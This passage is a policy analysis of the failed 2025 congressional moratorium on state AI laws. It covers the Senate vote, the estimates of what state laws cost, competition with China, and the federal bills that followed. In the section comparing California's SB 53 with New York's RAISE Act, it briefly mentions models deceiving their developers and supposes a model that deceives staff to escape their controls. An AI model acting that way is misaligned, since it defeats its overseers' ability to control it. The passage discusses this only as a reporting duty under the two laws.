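Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave AI unregulated. They distinguished a state's general law from an AI-specific addition to it. A privacy law that covers every company holding personal data would still have applied to those that use AI. If the state then required impact assessments only from companies that use AI models, the moratorium could have blocked that requirement and left the rest of the law in force.

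Some AI-specific rules, however, make general laws usable. In 2024 Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. A rejected applicant who never learns that software scored her has little reason to suspect that it discriminated and little chance of proving it. The Demand Progress letter argued that without such transparency, state regulators often could not enforce even discrimination law. R Street's distinction does not address this problem. The letter also called the ban a "total immunity provision", which was an exaggeration because federal law and much general state law would still have applied.

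Nobody could be sure how much general law would have survived the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the meanings of "regulating" and "comparable functions" could be disputed in court. In December, Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that experts still did not agree on what a generally applicable law was. His hard case was Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians from unauthorised commercial use of their voices. The act forbids imitation by any technology, so it looks general, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made imitation easy. Bullock found no earlier court decision that did much to settle the question.

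The opponents were right that the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The attorneys general went too far when they said it would have left Americans "entirely unprotected".

### A poll on the moratorium

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that criticised the moratorium, polled 763 people who had voted in 2024 with YouGov on June 18, 2025. It asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", and published the results as *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. Fifty-five per cent were opposed, 18 per cent in favour and 27 per cent not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

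The question was short and fairly neutral, but it left out the moratorium's exceptions and its backers' reasons. Wording made a large difference in a May survey of 1,022 voters, reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Fifty-nine per cent opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, while 81 per cent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

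### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who had spoken against the moratorium from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The Senate had 53 Republicans, so four of them could defeat the moratorium if all 47 non-Republicans also voted to strike it. If Cruz won one of the four back, the vote would be tied and the amendment to strike it would fail.

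Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn on Sunday, June 29. Axios reported that she cared most about Tennessee's AI laws and children's online safety, on which she had long tried to pass federal legislation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also expected the deal to make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. The new text cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It listed laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, likeness or voice as examples of generally applicable laws that states could still enforce.

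It also required that an exempt law not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained that same evening, in *The AI Moratorium*, why this condition could defeat the exemption. The ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations, so nearly all its burden falls on AI companies, and a company could call that disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock thought the condition applied to every item on the list of exempt laws, because a comma separated it from the list. The sentence could also be read to apply the condition only to the last item, the common law.

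The libertarian magazine Reason took the opposite view, that the compromise made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. The new text did at least mention those laws, but its burden test also applied to other general laws. Arnold and Bullock thought the test could remove protection for state rules on data and facial recognition that the earlier text might have spared.

On Monday advocacy groups took this analysis to Senate leaders. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) called the new text "a clever Trojan horse". *Senators reject 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that about 140 organisations, most of them left-leaning, made the same objection in an open letter. Bannon said he phoned Blackburn himself. Cantwell called the revision "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields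 online platforms from some liability for users' posts.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked the states. She joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine in offering an amendment to strike the whole provision, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

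According to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, voting opened at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Before voting to strike his own provision, Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Trump had said nothing specific about the ban in public. Cruz blamed "outside interests", naming China and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, among others. As Brown and O'Brien noted, he did not mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

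Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. His reason is unclear. He opposed Trump's wider bill and voted against it later that day, but that does not explain why he voted to keep this part of it. He was not voting no on everything, either. According to the Senate Press Gallery log, every Republican voted earlier that night to waive a budget rule for an amendment on teachers. Someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo that the vote may have been a mistake.

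### What the margin meant

Markey said the result "sent a clear message" that Congress would not sell out children and local communities to technology billionaires. But the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium included Cruz, who went on to promise another attempt, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 opposed it on its merits.

The other votes that night also make it unlikely that all 99 senators sincerely opposed the moratorium. Democratic amendments on clean energy, Medicaid and school vouchers failed narrowly, mostly along party lines, and Blackburn's was the only amendment that senators adopted by recorded vote before dawn. Perrigo reported that Republicans dropped the moratorium once it was clear they lacked the votes. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz, via The Hill, acknowledging that many senators "would prefer not to vote on this matter".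 Once the provision was certain to lose, senators gained nothing by defending it, which is the best explanation of the margin but does not explain why Cruz lost his majority in the first place.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argues that it failed because Cruz had to bend the text to fit the budget rules and used language that reached further than he said, not because almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. Blackburn's reversal supports this, since it followed an analysis of a single clause. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) adds that Republicans objected to putting their states' broadband grants at risk, which the measure did only because of the budget rules. But the governors and attorneys general objected to losing their laws, and better drafting would not have satisfied them.

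Putting the moratorium in the budget bill let Cruz avoid the 60-vote hurdle, but it also gave individual opponents unusual power, because Republicans could barely pass the bill. The House had approved it by one vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, threatened to oppose the final version if the AI provision stayed in. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, removing the ban resolved a major objection for some conservatives. Republican leaders therefore had a reason to give up the moratorium even if most of their members liked it.

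Thierer told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". This helps explain why a measure with support from the White House and Republican leaders split the party. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, which made it an easy target for Bannon and Davis. But dislike of the companies had not stopped Blackburn from agreeing to a five-year ban.

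Transformer concluded that the vote was a victory for groups opposed to the technology industry more than for people worried about extreme risks from AI, and guessed that a moratorium limited to state laws on those risks would have passed. That narrower version was never put to a vote, but the guess fits what Blackburn did. She accepted the moratorium while she believed it would spare state laws on children and artists, and withdrew her support after lawyers and campaigners argued that it would not.

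## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

The two sides disagreed about values, such as how far Congress should override the states. They also disagreed about three matters of fact: what differing state laws cost, whether those laws help China, and whether Congress would have used a pause to write national rules.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate came from CCIA in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. He reached that total by adding two amounts.

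The smaller amount, $39 billion, would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research had found that AI makes the workers who use it 15 per cent more productive, and he assumed, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent. He multiplied the two to get a 3 per cent productivity gain, and assumed that competition would force contractors to pass all of it on to the government. The multiplication works only if an extra 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of workers already used it and adoption rose by a fifth, only 10 more in every 100 would start, and the saving would be about $20 billion.

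The other $561 billion, or about 94 per cent of the total, is extra tax revenue. Wagener began with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget-modelling group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That comes to about $660 billion in the final year. He phased the gain in from 2026 and multiplied each year's amount by 17.3 per cent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects.

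But Wagener attributes to preemption the entire gain that Penn Wharton forecast from AI, which would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while states could regulate it. In his text, he claims only that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly" and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. If he had applied the 20 per cent from his contracting estimate here too, the extra revenue would have been about $112 billion, and that figure would still rest on a guess.

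His projection of $47 billion for 2030 is not extravagant as a forecast of AI's effect on federal revenue. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that a team at Yale found revenue that year would change little if AI adds slowly to growth, and would rise by $216 billion if it adds rapidly.

Six months earlier, Wagener had published a lower estimate in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). It came to as much as $269 billion, made up of $204 billion in projected revenue and $65 billion in contract savings. In November he raised the revenue to $561 billion and lowered the contract savings to $39 billion because he had switched to different forecasts of AI's economic effects. Neither version measures what any state law costs. Economists could come closer to measuring that by comparing AI adoption before and after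 a state's law takes effect with adoption in similar states that have no such law.

### The Chamber's survey and cost model

The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees between June 6 and June 26, 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). Sixty-five per cent were concerned about complying with different state laws. The firms that did not use generative AI were mainly concerned about the quality of the tools, their cost, and legal or compliance issues, according to BizTech's *1 in 5 SMBs Use Generative AI Coding Tools* (2025). Legal worries therefore probably deter some owners, but those owners might fear a copyright claim or a breach of client confidentiality rather than state AI laws.

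Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, reported that a third of small businesses would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. This is the owners' prediction about their own behaviour, and up to then they had been adopting AI quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025) found that 58 per cent of small businesses used generative AI, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. The share using an AI platform was 60 per cent in California and 57 per cent in Colorado, even though 76 per cent of Colorado's owners worried about the cost of a patchwork of state laws.

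The survey shows no sign that state laws had slowed adoption, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. The average state contributed about 76 firms, which implies a margin of error of around 11 percentage points for a typical state's figure, and Colorado's AI Act had not yet taken effect.

The Chamber also estimated what Colorado's law would cost if every state adopted it. It took a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that the law would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1 per cent, applied it to the whole country, and arrived at a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. Because the model assumes the same law in every state, it measures the cost of strict requirements and leaves out the expense of learning fifty different laws, which was the backers' main complaint. A single federal law with Colorado's requirements would cost just as much.

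Colorado's experience cannot yet confirm or refute the projection. Legislators postponed the law until June 30, 2026. In spring 2026, an order barred the state's attorney general from opening investigations or enforcement actions under the law, and he had separately promised not to enforce it until the legislative session ended.

### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

CCIA counted 131 new state AI laws in 2025, but only through July 10. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 136 as of late November. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes and another 19 placed duties only on government bodies. Twenty-six, or about one for every two states, placed duties on private developers or users of AI. Fifteen of those covered a narrow business use, such as an insurer's use of software to review medical claims, and only four placed broad duties on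 developers.

Wagener warned that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, so state laws can differ without conflicting.

Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium on Twitter for an example of two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but he did not give an example. Checking a product against each definition costs money, though a company can obey all of them by treating the product as AI wherever the local definition covers it.

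One pair of laws appears to clash, but an employer covered by both can comply with both. Colorado's AI Act requires companies to keep hiring data so that they can show they did not discriminate, while California's privacy law lets people demand that a company delete their data. If a rejected applicant asks such an employer to delete her file, it can refuse, because California's law allows it to keep data that another law obliges it to keep. The employer does have to pay someone to find that exemption.

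An unanswered question on social media is weak evidence that no conflicts exist, and states have passed many more laws since it was asked. The backers could settle the point by naming two AI laws that no company can obey at once. The conflict Schruers described was over age checks and did not involve AI laws.

### One developer under two state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best test of the patchwork complaint as it applies to large developers, because both laws cover the most capable models. California enacted its law in September 2025 and New York in December.

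| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Large frontier developers, defined partly by revenue | Large frontier developers, defined partly by revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

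The two laws overlap most in the safety plans they require. When both were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that each would make developers explain how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. The laws' definitions are also similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both limit "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, and both count some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents.

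If a company found that its model had deceived staff to escape their controls, in a way that both the New York and California laws cover, it could send the same report to New York within 72 hours and to California well before the deadline there. The second law adds a filing and a regulator who may ask different questions, but it does not require the company to build a second model or safety programme. Twenty such laws would be more of a nuisance, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating these models through published safety plans.

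### Who would have gained from a pause

The main duties in these two laws do not apply to small companies, so large developers had the clearest interest in stopping laws like them. The backers' letters, however, had mostly emphasised the burden on small companies.

Crenshaw and Richards gave the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand into other states. If she used it to write advertisements, none of the 26 laws on MultiState's list would obviously apply to her. If she put a chatbot on her website that customers in Maine could mistake for a person, she would have to add a notice. A start-up selling a mental health chatbot would be much worse off, because Illinois, Nevada and Utah each passed different rules for such products in 2025.

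The Chamber's figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California seems to contradict this, but it includes the cost of new privacy and cybersecurity rules. California's privacy act also exempts most businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, which would include many coffee shops. Crenshaw and Richards nevertheless suggested that the 29.2 million small businesses outside California would have to absorb significant costs to operate in every market.

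Small companies that build AI products in regulated fields such as health would probably have saved the most from a pause, relative to their revenue. The largest developers would have saved more in total, because the most ambitious state laws targeted them. The typical small business, which buys AI tools rather than building them, had less at stake. This ranking is based on reading the laws. To estimate the savings, researchers would need data on what companies of different sizes spend on compliance.

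### State laws and competition with China

The backers' second factual claim was that state laws would help China catch up. By December 2026, China was close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared models on an index of benchmark scores. The best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. On December 3 it scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, so China was ahead in open-weight models.

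Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. Both comparisons exclude unreleased models, and benchmarks may understate the American lead in practical use. A June analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), estimated that Chinese models needed another one to two years to match American ones at long, complex programming tasks.

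A backer of the moratorium could point out that Chinese models were catching up while American states passed many AI laws. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out, according to Raschka. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026.

But several other changes over the same period are more plausible causes. Chinese developers may have used distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. American export controls limit the advanced chips China can buy, which should widen the gap, but Huxiu argued that they also pushed Chinese companies to make their models more efficient. It attributed the remaining American lead to data from users around the world and to better products built around the models.

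The state laws of 2025 also seem unlikely to have delayed American developers by months. Most did not apply to model development, and SB 53, which did, mainly requires companies to document and disclose their safety practices. The backers have a better argument about laws that states might pass later, or laws that discourage businesses from using AI, but a ranking of the best models would not show the effects of either.

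China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Since 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In June 2025, as Obsolete noted, Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams to prevent cheating. These rules did not stop Chinese companies from narrowing the gap with the United States, though they may have slowed them down. Complying with one national set of rules is also a different burden from complying with fifty sets of state rules.

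None of these comparisons isolates the effect of American state law. Doing so would be difficult even with better data, because every leading American developer sells in California and is subject to its laws, so there are no similar American companies to compare them with. Records of how long state requirements delayed particular models would help, but only the companies have them.

### Whether Congress would have written a national rule

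During the moratorium debate, Richards (2025) argued on behalf of the Chamber that "with bipartisan interest and enough time, Congress is well-positioned to lead". Opponents expected the moratorium to leave a gap that Congress would not fill. Each side can cite some of what Congress did after July 2025 as support.

The next attempt resembled the first. In November and December 2025, Trump urged Congress to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy bill. Reason reported that three House Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, opposed it as federal overreach, and that Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. During this attempt, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any new moratorium would need to include some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

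Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD money left over after they had paid for broadband networks. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court struck them down. The framework the White House published in March 2026 only made recommendations to Congress.

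In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired three years of preemption with federal rules for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft would have left alone state laws on the use of AI products after their release, such as those on companion chatbots, but could have overridden state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

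The FRONTIER Act of July 23 was narrower, covering only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described this as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law would take over, a link the moratorium had lacked.

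Progress then slowed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said in October that a reported Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still a long way from a deal. Trahan switched to floor preemption on November 19, and by early December Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

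*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4: the revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would preempt stronger state laws. One Republican backed the SAFE AI Act, and none backed the other two. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, Congress had not passed the kind of national rule that the moratorium's backers had promised.

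That is a poor record, but it does not show what Congress would have done during a pause, because no pause was in force. Seventeen months is also a small part of the ten-year pause the House had approved, and members of both parties did produce detailed proposals during those months.

A moratorium could have made it easier or harder to agree on federal rules. Much of the disagreement over the 2026 bills was about preemption, so members of Congress might have found it easier to agree on the rules if they had already settled that question. But the industry wanted preemption, and by the end of 2025 it seemed that companies would have to accept some federal regulation to get it. The moratorium would have given them preemption in advance, for five or ten years, and left them with less reason to support a bill that regulated them.

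The second effect seems more likely to have dominated. Obernolte moved from a moratorium with no federal rules in 2025 to a bill with audits and incident reporting in 2026, after attempts to get preemption alone had failed. But Bullock observed that Washington's attitude to AI risk shifted sharply after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The announcement might have pushed Congress to draft safety rules even if state laws had been on hold.
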